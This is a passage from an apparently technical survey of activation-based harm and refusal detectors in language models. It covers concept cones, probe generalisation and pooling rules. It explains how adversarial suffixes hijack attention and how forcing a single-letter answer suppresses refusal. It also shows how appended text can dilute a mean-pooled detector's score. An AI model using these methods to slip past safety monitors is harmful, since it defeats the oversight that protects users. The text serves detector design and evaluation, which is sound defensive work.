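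Retraining the model can also rotate the direction. In three model families, the direction rotated by 17° to 39° between the raw text predictor and the chat model, and the old direction kept working. In Gemma 3 it rotated by 73°, and the old direction's detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was 18%, versus 75% for a newly fitted one. The old direction's AUROC was still 0.92, which is within the range for swapped extraction methods, so detectors with swapped extraction methods may also have lost much of their detection rate at a strict threshold.

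### Concept cones

The directions described so far all come from averaging or classifying activations. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead searched for every direction that controls refusal. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal more likely, and that removing it make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They started from random vectors and adjusted them step by step to meet both requirements.

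They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination of N perpendicular vectors with weights that are zero or positive:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them, and with three it is shaped like the corner of a room. A negative weight would move backwards along a refusal direction, which makes refusal less likely.

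Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and measuring how often removing each one led to a harmful answer. Cones with up to five dimensions worked in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tried. The weakest directions became less effective as the cones gained dimensions, and did so faster in the smaller Qwen models.

A linear detector has only one direction, w, so it can measure only part of such a mechanism. If w = b₁, the score is the same whether the activation's component along b₂ is 0 or 5. Placing w in the middle of the cone helps, but in five dimensions the middle direction has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with each of the five vectors, so a change of 5 along b₂ changes the score by 2.2.

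Perpendicular directions can still belong to the same mechanism, because later layers mix them. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed, although each new one was generally weaker than those before it. Removing four or more of them together had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction.

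Adversarial suffixes reduced the activations' component along one of these independent directions and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. A detector that measures only the difference-in-means direction could miss part of such a change.

Like the steering results, most of these experiments show what can cause refusal rather than how well a direction separates prompts. The search also used the same target responses for all directions, which may have prevented it from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

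### Why refusal uses so few directions

Refusal may be concentrated in a few directions because models learn to refuse in almost the same words each time. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, August 2026) tested this idea on a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Training a model on a refusal pushes its last-layer activation towards the output vector for the refusal's first token. If every refusal starts with "I'm sorry", training gives the activations for all harmful prompts nearly the same push.

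To measure the concentration, Labunets subtracted the average harmless activation from each harmful prompt's activation and computed the stable rank of the resulting vectors:

stable rank = total squared length of the vectors / the largest share of that total along any one direction

The share here is an amount of squared length, not a percentage. The stable rank is 1 if all the vectors are parallel, and k if they are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions. For sets of 60 harmful prompts, the stable rank was only about 1 to 3.

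The stable rank of the training data can be computed in the same way, by representing each refusal's first token as a one-hot vector. It equals 1 divided by the fraction of refusals that start with the most common first token, so it is 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 16 if they are divided equally among 16 first tokens.

In the main experiment, Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Labunets then compared the first saved version of each fine-tuned model that refused at least 60% of the prompts. When the openings were more varied, the activations had a higher stable rank and removing the difference in means suppressed fewer refusals. The unmodified model showed a similar but weaker pattern for refusals across different prompt sets.

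This evidence comes from one small model, and Labunets does not expect varied openings to be a complete defence. They could also make detection harder, because if training spreads refusal over more directions, a single weighted sum measures less of it. This is only a possibility, since the experiments measured the effect of removing a direction, not the accuracy of a detector.

### Do probes work on new datasets?

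An angle between two directions matters in practice only if it changes decisions. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined decisions directly in *False Sense of Security*. They trained classifiers on the last token's final-layer activation in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples were everyday instructions from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

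| Test prompts | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training datasets | 98.8% to 100% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 79.2% to 95.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 0% to 30.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 0.4% to 43.4% |

Random guessing would catch half of the harmful prompts, so a detector that catches 1% is following some pattern that leads it to class harmful prompts as harmless. One likely pattern is format, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist of instructions. A classifier that only separated questions from instructions would do very well in training and then class almost every AdvBench prompt as harmless.

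Differences in training data and metrics may explain why these results seem to contradict Llorente-Saguer, whose detectors had an average AUROC of 0.98 on a test set that included three unseen sources of prompts. Llorente-Saguer trained them on AdvBench and Alpaca, so both classes consisted of instructions. AUROC also doesn't depend on a threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at the threshold from training. If a new dataset lowers all scores by the same amount, a fixed threshold can miss every harmful prompt while AUROC stays high. Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures don't distinguish between such a shift and a wrong direction.

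They ran three further tests to find out what the activation-based classifiers had learned. In the first, a classifier that counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on held-out prompts from the training datasets, mostly above 95%. Wording alone can therefore separate the datasets, but this test doesn't show that the activation-based classifiers relied on it.

In a second, more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these rewritten prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, the classifiers flagged only 0% to 17% of them.

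This test may not isolate the effect of structure. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, so some rewritten prompts may have resembled misspelt harmful requests. Rephrasing could have corrected the odd wording as well as changing the structure. The large swing still shows that wording can determine the outcome when the request is harmless throughout.

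In the third test, the classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process, often because of alarming words alone.

Reading an earlier layer did not solve the problem, and neither did replacing the classifier with logistic regression or a small neural network. Yet three of the models classified 96.5% to 100% of prompts correctly when Wang and colleagues asked them whether each prompt was safe, so these models can evidently distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones. But the question itself may cause a model to compute a judgement that is absent from its activations when it processes the prompt alone, so the result doesn't show that a better probe would have worked.

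Developers should test a detector on whole datasets left out of training, as well as on random held-out prompts from the training datasets, and should match the format of harmful and harmless examples. A detector that has passed only the usual random-split test may have learned to tell which dataset a prompt came from.

### Do probes work on new attack methods?

A detector trained on known jailbreaks must also work on new ones. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They ran the attempts on five open models and labelled each by whether it got a harmful answer. They trained probes to predict that label from the last token's activation, using equal numbers of successes and failures.

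When the training set covered all the attack methods, the probes' accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. In those cases, activation patterns associated with success under the training methods must have been associated with failure under the omitted one.

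Kirch and colleagues also tried two kinds of non-linear probe, which can draw a curved boundary, but neither transferred reliably. The exception was Ministral 8B, where all three kinds of probe did consistently better on unfamiliar methods. They describe this model as having no safety fine-tuning, and it was the easiest of the five to jailbreak. Jailbreak success on this model may depend less on how a particular method gets around refusal.

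These probes predicted whether an attack would succeed, not whether the request was harmful. Every attempt contained a harmful request, so a perfect harm detector would flag them all, and the probes' low accuracy doesn't estimate how many a real harm detector would miss. The result applies most directly to detectors that predict whether the model will refuse. Training such a detector on many known attacks gives little assurance that it will work on a new one.

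Harm detectors can fail on a new method too, as Bosco and Srinivasan's RWKV-6 detector did on the persona template.

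## How does editing a prompt move its activation?

Editing a prompt changes its activation and can move it across the detector's boundary, even when the boundary stays fixed. Whether it crosses depends on how far the activation moves and in which direction.

### Parallel and orthogonal displacement

Let h be the activation before an edit and h′ the activation after it. The displacement d = h′ − h has a parallel part, which lies along w, and an orthogonal part, at right angles to it:

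d = d∥ + d⊥

Only the parallel part changes the score:

new score = w·(h + d) + b = old score + ‖w‖ ‖d‖ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between d and w. Suppose w has length 1, the threshold is zero, a harmful prompt scores 6, and an edit moves the prompt's activation by a distance of 10.

| Cosine between d and w | Parallel part | Length of orthogonal part | New score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
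| 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| −0.5 | −5 | 8.7 | 1 | Yes |
| −0.7 | −7 | 7.1 | −1 | No |

The score reaches zero at a cosine of −0.6. An edit at −0.7 therefore stops the prompt from being flagged, while an edit at −0.5 that moves the activation equally far does not, even though their angles to w differ by only 14°.

A displacement in a random direction would rarely change the detector's decision, just as a random tilt of w rarely does. Its cosine with w is typically about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, so a displacement of length 10 would change the score by only 0.16. Changing the score by 6 would take a length of nearly 400. Edits that flip decisions therefore move the activation in a direction related to w.

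The part of the displacement orthogonal to the detector's direction w can still change the model's answer through later layers. It also affects detectors that use cosine similarity, such as the gate in conditional activation steering. For example, if an activation has length 10 and a component of 6 along w, its cosine with w is 0.6. Adding a displacement of length 10 at right angles to both w and the activation leaves the component at 6 but increases the activation's length to 14.1, so the cosine falls to 0.42. Several published measurements of edits are cosines, so part of a reported fall can come from a longer activation rather than a smaller component along w.

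The same edit can change two detectors' scores by different amounts. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, so an edit that moves the activation 10 units directly against the refusal direction would lower a refusal score by 10 but a harmfulness score by only about 1. Chua and colleagues found a similar separation in five model families.

### One-word edits

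Zhang and colleagues measured how adding a single word to a prompt changes the activation just before the model's reply. They made two versions of each of 96 prompts, one with a harm-related word added and one with a neutral word of matched length, and subtracted one version's activation from the other's. This cancels the effect that adding any word would have. With 24 word pairs, they could split each difference into a component shared by all the words and prompts, one specific to the prompt, one specific to the word, and a remainder.

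In Qwen3.5-4B, at one of the two tokens measured, the shared component accounted for 30% of the displacement's squared length, the prompt for 32%, the word for 15% and the remainder for 23%. If a detector's weights pointed along the shared component, their cosine with a displacement would typically be about √0.30, or 0.55, compared with 0.016 for a random direction. On prompts and words left out of the fit, the harm word moved the activation the expected way along this direction 95% of the time. Larger moves were associated with larger increases in refusal (rank correlation 0.65).

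The harm words in that experiment had no role in the request. Zhang and colleagues also tested words that did have a role. They picked the word in each prompt that usually moves activations furthest toward refusal and replaced it with a milder synonym. On harmless prompts that most models refuse, this lowered the projection by 0.61 to 0.88 standard deviations across the eight models. Replacing an unimportant word lowered it by at most 0.08.

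If a detector's scores on these prompts followed a bell curve centred on its threshold, it would flag half of them. Lowering every score by 0.75 standard deviations would mean that it no longer flagged 27% of the prompts, more than half of those it had flagged before. That would be an improvement, since these prompts are harmless.

A word's effect depends heavily on the prompt around it. The measured change in projection predicted the change in refusal, with rank correlations from 0.31 to 0.80 across the models. But when Zhang and colleagues predicted the change from the average effects of the old and new words in other prompts, the correlations were only −0.05 to 0.16. A developer therefore has to run the model on the edited prompt to find the edit's displacement, rather than look up the words in a table.

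Many of these edits may have changed the meaning of the request. One independent AI judge accepted only 33% of the synonym replacements as the same request, and another accepted 53%. The judges also rejected some replacements of unimportant words, but far fewer. On the edits that both judges accepted, refusal still fell by 5 to 20 percentage points, so a change of meaning doesn't explain the whole effect.

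These measurements use a direction built from word pairs. This direction is probably more sensitive to single words than the usual one, which is built from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so a standard refusal detector may not show shifts of the same size.

### Changing the format of a question

An edit can lower the projection without replacing any alarming word. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) compared open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same questions from WMDP, a standard test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama 3.1 8B refused some of the open-ended questions most of the time but almost never refused their multiple-choice versions.

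For the questions the model mostly refused, the average cosine with the refusal direction at layer 11 was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open format and about 0.04 in multiple choice. Benign prompts averaged 0.03, and a reference set of harmful prompts averaged 0.34. Switching to multiple choice therefore moved these hazardous questions almost to the benign average.

A detector with its threshold halfway between the two reference sets, at about 0.19, would miss the typical question in either format. The model mostly refused the open versions even though their cosines were only a third as large as those of the harmful reference prompts. Lowering the threshold to catch these questions would probably flag more benign prompts too.

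Most of the change in the model's behaviour came from the instruction to answer with a single letter. When Epifantsev and colleagues added it, the probability that Llama's reply began with its usual refusal word fell from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling the model only that the question was multiple choice left the probability at 0.34 to 0.52. The single-letter instruction had the same effect whether it came before the user's message or inside it.

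Disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letter raised the probability of the refusal word from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling other heads in the same layers changed little. Choosing a letter seems to compete with refusing, but these heads explain only a small part of the effect. In Qwen3 8B, disabling the heads did not bring refusal back, and the difference in cosine was much weaker and noisier.

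### How suffixes lower the score

Adversarial suffixes can produce much larger falls. Since tokens can't attend to later ones, an appended suffix leaves the activations of the request unchanged. It changes the activations of the tokens that follow it, including the last token of the template.

Arditi and colleagues ran Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful instructions in three forms: unedited, with one adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, the activation's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was high for the unedited instructions and stayed high with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

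To find the source of the fall, they split the activation's projection on the refusal direction r into one term for each component that writes to the residual stream:

r·h = r·(token embedding) + sum of r·(attention head outputs) + sum of r·(MLP outputs)

Adding the adversarial suffix sharply reduced the terms for the eight attention heads that had the largest terms on harmful instructions. It also moved these heads' attention from the instruction to the suffix.

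Moving attention away from the request lowers the projection because a head's attention weights add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average vectors computed from the current and earlier tokens. Suppose that, at the token the detector reads, a head gives 80% of its attention to the request, whose vectors have an average projection of 5 on r, and the other tokens contribute nothing. The head adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the projection. If a suffix reduces the request's share to 20%, the head adds only 1, even though the request is still in the prompt. Ordinary added text could compete for attention in the same way, though the random suffixes barely lowered the cosine.

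This account is based on one suffix and one small model, and Arditi and colleagues don't present it as a full explanation. They also note that Zou and colleagues had earlier found that suffixes did not significantly alter the model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can be true if the suffixes mainly suppress refusal, which would favour detectors built on harmfulness.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested a similar account on a much larger scale. They generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B with GCG, a widely used search method, and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. They then sampled 1,000 of the successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later group of tokens at a time. Blocking attention to the template tokens consistently made the attack fail, while blocking attention to the other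 groups did so only occasionally.

They also tested the reverse by copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one with the same instruction. In most of the 300 pairs tested, the failed attack then succeeded. These interventions show that the information reaching the template tokens helps cause the jailbreak, which a correlation between attention and refusal could not establish.

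Some suffixes work on many more instructions than others. For each of 350 suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of the attention output at the last template token came from the suffix. Suffixes that contributed more at layer 20 tended to work on more instructions, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The pattern remained among only the prompts the model had refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success.

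Ben-Tov and colleagues also weakened the attacks by cutting the top 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens by 90%. Attack success fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2 2B, to 16% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and to 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by about 2 percentage points or less. The suffixes were not designed to get around this change, so the results don't show how well it would work against suffixes that were.

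Ben-Tov and colleagues measured attention contributions, not projections on the refusal direction. They leave open how the two are related and what part the MLPs play. MLPs seem to matter a good deal for one-word edits. In Qwen3.5-4B, Zhang and colleagues measured the shift along their own direction and found that MLPs contributed 73% of it, while attention heads reading the harm word directly contributed about 1%. An MLP works on one token at a time, so earlier layers must still carry information about the word to the end of the prompt. But most of the shift appears after that transfer, and a defence that only limits attention to suspicious words might do little to reduce it.

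### Which suffixes succeed?

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, examined how displacement relates to jailbreak success, using 100 harmful questions and four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. They generated 100 suffixes per question for Qwen and Llama 3.2, or 10,000 per model, but had only one per question for Vicuna and Llama 2. They then tried suffixes made for one question on the others, and another language model judged whether each attack had worked.

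They describe each attack with three quantities. Let h be the activation of the question alone, h′ the activation with the suffix, and r the refusal direction:

- **Refusal connectivity** is r·h, the projection of the question before anyone adds a suffix.
- **Suffix push** is r·h − r·h′, the amount by which the suffix lowers the projection.
- **Orthogonal shift** is the length of the part of h′ − h at right angles to r.

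For a detector with w = r, refusal connectivity is the starting score without the constant b, and suffix push is how much the suffix lowers the score. In the worked example with a cosine of −0.5, the push is 5 and the orthogonal shift is 8.7. The detector's decision depends only on the starting score and the push, but a jailbreak's success can also depend on the orthogonal shift.

Ball and colleagues first used logistic regression to predict success from each quantity alone. They standardised the quantities, so each coefficient gives the change in the log-odds of success when that quantity rises by one standard deviation. If the coefficient is 1.21, for example, that rise multiplies the odds by e^1.21, or about 3.4.

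| Quantity used alone | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −0.12 | −0.28 | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| Suffix push | 1.21 | −0.05 | 1.53 | 0.93 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.97 | 0.29 | 2.00 | 0.82 |
| Question–suffix pairs | 800,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 800,000 |

A high starting score on its own gave little protection. One extra standard deviation lowered the odds of a jailbreak by 6% in Llama 3.2, 11% in Qwen and 24% in Vicuna, but raised them by 23% in Llama 2. Suffix push had a much larger effect in every model except Vicuna.

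All of these coefficients are statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than the number of pairs suggests. The same questions recur throughout the data, and each has only one starting score, so even the regressions with 800,000 pairs use starting scores from at most 100 questions.

Ball and colleagues then put all three quantities and their pairwise products into one regression. They also fitted this regression to suffixes made on one model and tried on another.

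| Quantity, used jointly | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen | Qwen to Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.43 | −1.37 | −0.22 (n.s.) | −0.30 | −1.43 | −0.12 (n.s.) |
| Suffix push | 2.46 | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.88 | 1.12 | −0.12 (n.s.) |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.17 | 0.27 | 1.20 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.63 (n.s.) |
| Pseudo R² | 0.28 | 0.069 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

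"n.s." means not significantly different from zero. Suffixes made on Qwen rarely worked on Llama 3.2, so there were too few successes to estimate the effects in the last column.

In Llama 2, the coefficient for refusal connectivity goes from 0.21 when it is the only predictor to −0.22 in the joint regression. The joint value is not significant, so it is weak evidence that a high starting score protects Llama 2. In Qwen and Vicuna, the coefficients become much more negative in the joint regression.

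These changes make sense because the starting score is part of the definition of push. In the joint regression, raising the starting score while holding the push fixed also raises the final score, so the starting score should have a strong negative coefficient if the final score matters. When the starting score is the only predictor, the push is not held fixed, and a higher starting score may come with a larger push. For example, if a suffix lowers one question from 6 to 1 and another from 9 to 1, both end at the same score even though the second started 3 points higher. Arditi and colleagues' suffix had roughly this effect on average, since it lowered the scores of harmful instructions to the level of harmless ones.

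The coefficient for push in Vicuna also changes, from −0.05 to 1.12, when the regression accounts for the starting score. Vicuna may answer some of the questions without any suffix, and Ball and colleagues link this possibility to its unusually wide spread of starting projections. A suffix needs little push to succeed on such questions, which would hide the effect of push in a regression that omits the starting score.

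Pseudo R² measures how much better a regression fits the outcomes than a baseline that gives every pair the same chance of success, on a scale from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (a perfect fit). Within a single language model, the values range from 0.069 in Vicuna to 0.28 in Qwen, so even the three quantities together leave most of the variation in success unexplained.

The similarity of two questions only slightly helped predict whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. Adding similarity to the joint regression raised pseudo R² from 0.069 to 0.117 in Vicuna and by less than 0.02 in the other models. A developer therefore can't assume that a suffix found on one topic will work only on similar requests.

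Orthogonal shift predicted success in all four models even after the regression accounted for push. This movement doesn't change the score of a linear detector on r. If a suffix gets a harmful answer mainly through orthogonal movement, the score therefore stays high and the detector still flags the prompt, even though the model failed to refuse it.

### Does a high starting score protect a prompt?

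The regressions compare questions that differ in many ways besides their starting scores. Ball and colleagues also changed each question's starting score by generating ten paraphrases of it, then compared the change in projection with the change in how often suffixes worked.

The correlation between the change in projection and attack success was −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2. Both correlations are statistically significant, and as expected, a higher projection went with fewer successful attacks. But if these are ordinary linear correlations, the change in projection accounts for only 0.6% of the variation in attack success in Qwen and 3% in Llama 3.2. Some paraphrases also put the question in a hypothetical scenario, which could affect success in other ways.

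The starting score is therefore a poor guide to which prompts will resist a suffix. It indicates how large a shift is needed to cross the detector's threshold, but the actual shift varies between suffixes and between prompts, and can be measured only by running the model on the edited prompt. A large margin is better than a small one if the shift is the same, but the evidence gives little reason to expect that.

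These results concern whether the model gave a harmful answer, not whether a detector flagged the prompt. Starting scores might predict a detector's decisions better, because the final score is the starting score minus the push. The study does not report how often the final score crossed a detector's threshold.

### Everyday edits on deployed models

Outside researchers can't read the activations of closed models, but they can count how often an edit changes the answer. Heverin (2026) did this in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, starting with 66 prompts that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused. The prompts asked for material such as ransomware notes and malicious code. Each had 25 edited versions, written without using the model's replies to improve them. Heverin labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

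| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompts refused | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Partial compliance | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Full compliance | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Original prompts with at least one edit that escaped refusal | 31.8% | 27.7% |

Some of the edits that Heverin calls meaning-preserving changed the level of detail requested or made the requested answer more abstract. A model could reasonably refuse a request for working instructions and answer a request for a general description. The escape rates therefore combine the effects of changing the wording and changing the request.

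The escapes were concentrated in a minority of prompts. On GPT-4o, 18 prompts had at least one escape in 25 edits, and these averaged about four each. If every edit had the same independent 4.4% chance of escaping, about 67% of prompts would have had at least one escape, more than twice the observed share. The pattern was the same on GPT-4.1. An average refusal rate therefore does not show the large difference between prompts that were stable under all 25 edits and prompts that were not.

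The content of the request affected refusal more than the kind of edit did. GPT-4.1 did not refuse 24% of the edited requests for ransomware text, and GPT-4o did not refuse 16%. Both models refused every edited request classed as malware code. The kind of edit, such as giving the model a role or adding a hypothetical condition, had a statistically significant but small effect.

Heverin also summarises how mixed the outcomes are with refusal boundary entropy:

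H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of refusals, partial compliance and full compliance among the edited versions, and a share of zero adds nothing to H. If a model refuses 24 of 25 versions and fully complies with one, H is 0.24 bits. H is highest, at 1.58 bits, when all three outcomes are equally common. Over all edited prompts together, H was 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.29 for GPT-4o. When H was computed separately for each original prompt, the median was zero on both models.

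Entropy measures how consistently the model responds to different versions of a prompt, not whether its responses are safe. It is zero both when the model refuses all 25 versions and when it answers all 25, so it is only useful alongside the refusal rate.

Heverin observed only responses, although the measure's name suggests a boundary like a detector's. An edited prompt may avoid refusal because the original's activation was near a boundary, because the edit moved the activation far, or because the model samples its answers at random and would sometimes have complied with the original. Running each unedited prompt 25 times would help identify the effect of random sampling. Distinguishing the first two causes would require access to the activations.

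## What does surrounding text do to the score?

A suffix can lower the score at the last token while leaving the activations of the request unchanged. A detector that uses only the last token can therefore miss a signal that is still present earlier in the prompt. How far surrounding text can move the score depends on the pooling rule, which combines token scores into one score for the prompt.

### Pooling rules

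Suppose a prompt has T tokens, and token t has the score s_t = w·h_t + b. These are the common rules:

| Rule | Score for the prompt |
|---|---|
| Last token | s_T |
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T |
| Maximum | the largest s_t |
| Rolling mean | the largest average over any k consecutive tokens |
| Moving average | the largest e_t, where e_t = αs_t + (1 − α)e_{t−1} and e₀ = 0 |
| Softmax weighting | sum of s_t·e^(τs_t), divided by the sum of e^(τs_t) |

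Softmax weighting averages the token scores, giving higher scores more weight. With τ = 0 it is the plain mean, and as τ grows it approaches the maximum. An attention probe also takes a weighted average, but it computes the weights with a separate learned projection instead of from the scores themselves (*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, 2026).

The most accurate rule for scoring a text from its tokens varies by task. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), which used texts of at most 512 tokens, average AUROC was 0.952 for the last token, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations that might lead to significant harm. Last-token probes consistently did poorly, while mean, softmax and attention probes did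 best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for environmental topics and the maximum for social and governance topics.

These comparisons measure accuracy on a fixed set of texts. They don't show how a prompt's score changes when someone adds text to it.

### Dilution

Suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful request score +3 each, the threshold is zero, and n tokens of other text score −0.5 each. The mean is

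(20 × 3 − 0.5n) / (20 + n) = (60 − 0.5n) / (20 + n)

The mean score is zero when n = 120 and negative for any larger n. A long paragraph of ordinary text is enough to stop a mean-pooled detector from flagging the request, even though every token of the request still scores +3. A user can cause this accidentally by pasting in a document.

As the added text grows, the mean falls toward −0.5, the average score of that text, so a detector with a threshold of −1 would flag this request no matter how much of that text surrounded it.

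Bosco and Srinivasan observed both effects when they appended harmless sentences to harmful prompts. At its original threshold, their mean-pooled detector flagged 81% of the prompts after four sentences, 30% after six and 6% after eight. They then lowered the threshold to −18, which gave a 1% false positive rate on their benign prompts. The detector now flagged every harmful prompt, even with 256 added sentences, because the average levelled off near zero.

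Lowering the threshold may make the detector flag more harmless prompts, which this test doesn't measure. If the added sentences also average near zero on their own, the new threshold would flag a harmless prompt made up only of such sentences. They might score lower without a harmful request before them, so the size of this problem is unclear.

Softmax weighting makes dilution much harder. In the example, each request token has weight e^(3τ) and each added token has weight e^(−0.5τ), so the score stays positive as long as

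60·e^(3τ) > 0.5n·e^(−0.5τ), or n < 120·e^(3.5τ)

The score becomes negative after 3,974 added tokens with τ = 1 and after about 131,600 with τ = 2. Text with a very low score is even less effective, because its weight shrinks faster than its score falls. Seven tokens that score −10 would make the plain mean negative, but making the softmax-weighted mean negative with τ = 1 would take more than 2.6 million.

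### Why appended text cannot lower a maximum

Since later tokens can't change earlier activations, appending m tokens to a prompt leaves the scores s₁ to s_T exactly as they were, and

max(s₁, …, s_{T+m}) ≥ max(s₁, …, s_T)

because the longer list contains every score in the shorter one. If the maximum was above the threshold before, it remains above it whatever text follows. This is a certificate, meaning a proof that no edit within a stated set changes the detector's decision. Here the set is every possible continuation of a flagged prompt.

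The proof does not depend on the prompt's margin or on how far an edit moves any activation. It also needs no extra runs of the model, unlike erase-and-check, which screens many shortened copies of the prompt.

Rolling means and moving averages have the same property when the detector takes their maximum, because every average that ends within the original prompt keeps its value. The argument also covers Falcon-Mamba and other recurrent models that process text from left to right. It does not cover detectors that read only the last token, take the mean over all tokens or use softmax weighting.

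Appended text can lower the score if the detector takes the maximum of the activations instead of the maximum of the token scores. Some detectors that use "max pooling", including Llorente-Saguer's, first find the largest value of each activation dimension across all tokens and then apply the weights. Suppose w = (1, −1), b = 0, and a one-token request has activation (3, 0), so it scores 3. An appended token with activation (0, 4) scores −4, so the maximum token score is still 3. But the largest values in the two dimensions are now (3, 4), which lowers the max-pooled score from 3 to −1.

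### Where the guarantee stops

Chat templates add tokens after the user's message. Text appended to the message comes before those template tokens and can change their activations, so the guarantee covers only scores from the original message. If a template token was the only one above the threshold, appended text could remove the flag. The guarantee also has a small exception where the appended text begins, because its first characters may merge with the message's last token.

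Text placed before a request can change the activation of every token in the request, and therefore the detector's score. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. That paper studied concepts such as factuality and ethics, not refusal. But Bosco and Srinivasan's RWKV-6 detector missed every harmful request inside a persona template, which shows that surrounding text can also hide harmful requests.

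In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) found that activation probes and language models that read the text both detected harmful passages less accurately when more text came before them. The longer sessions also had different content, so length may not be the only cause.

The guarantee doesn't cover rewording either, because rewording replaces the tokens whose scores the proof relies on. It also doesn't help with requests the detector misses in their original form. It ensures only that appending text to harmful prompts can't increase the number the detector misses, apart from the template and join exceptions.

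The same property can cause false alarms that later words cannot correct. In the question "How do I kill a child process?", the model computes the activation for "child" before it reaches "process". If that activation scores above the threshold, a maximum-based detector flags the question even though "process" makes it harmless. A last-token detector can use an activation that reflects the whole question.

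### A test with text fitted to the detector

On Falcon-Mamba, Bosco and Srinivasan also appended text optimized against their detector. The share of harmful prompts that the mean-pooled detector flagged fell from 1.00 to 0.00, so the gate it controlled never switched on. Attack success rose from 6.7% to 95.0%.

A detector that used softmax weighting, which the paper calls harm-weighted pooling, still flagged every prompt, as did one that used the maximum. The median mean-pooled score had fallen from 7.8 to −7.7, while the median harm-weighted score fell only from 46.0 to 45.7. The harm-weighted detector again flagged every prompt when the text was fitted to it instead.

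But the detectors in this comparison also had different thresholds. The mean-pooled detector had a threshold of zero, while the other two had thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate. With its threshold set the same way, the mean-pooled detector also flagged every prompt, so its complete failure was due to the threshold as well as the pooling rule.

Dilution barely affects the harm-weighted pool in Bosco and Srinivasan's detector, because harmful tokens score so much higher than the rest that added tokens have almost no weight. They describe the pool as invariant to dilution by construction, but the example with 3,974 added tokens shows that this is not true in general. Their test does not cover text placed before the request or attackers who rewrite the harmful content. They write that only the second is outside the test and that such rewriting changes the request, but an attacker can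 reword a request without changing what it asks for.

### Long prompts on Gemini

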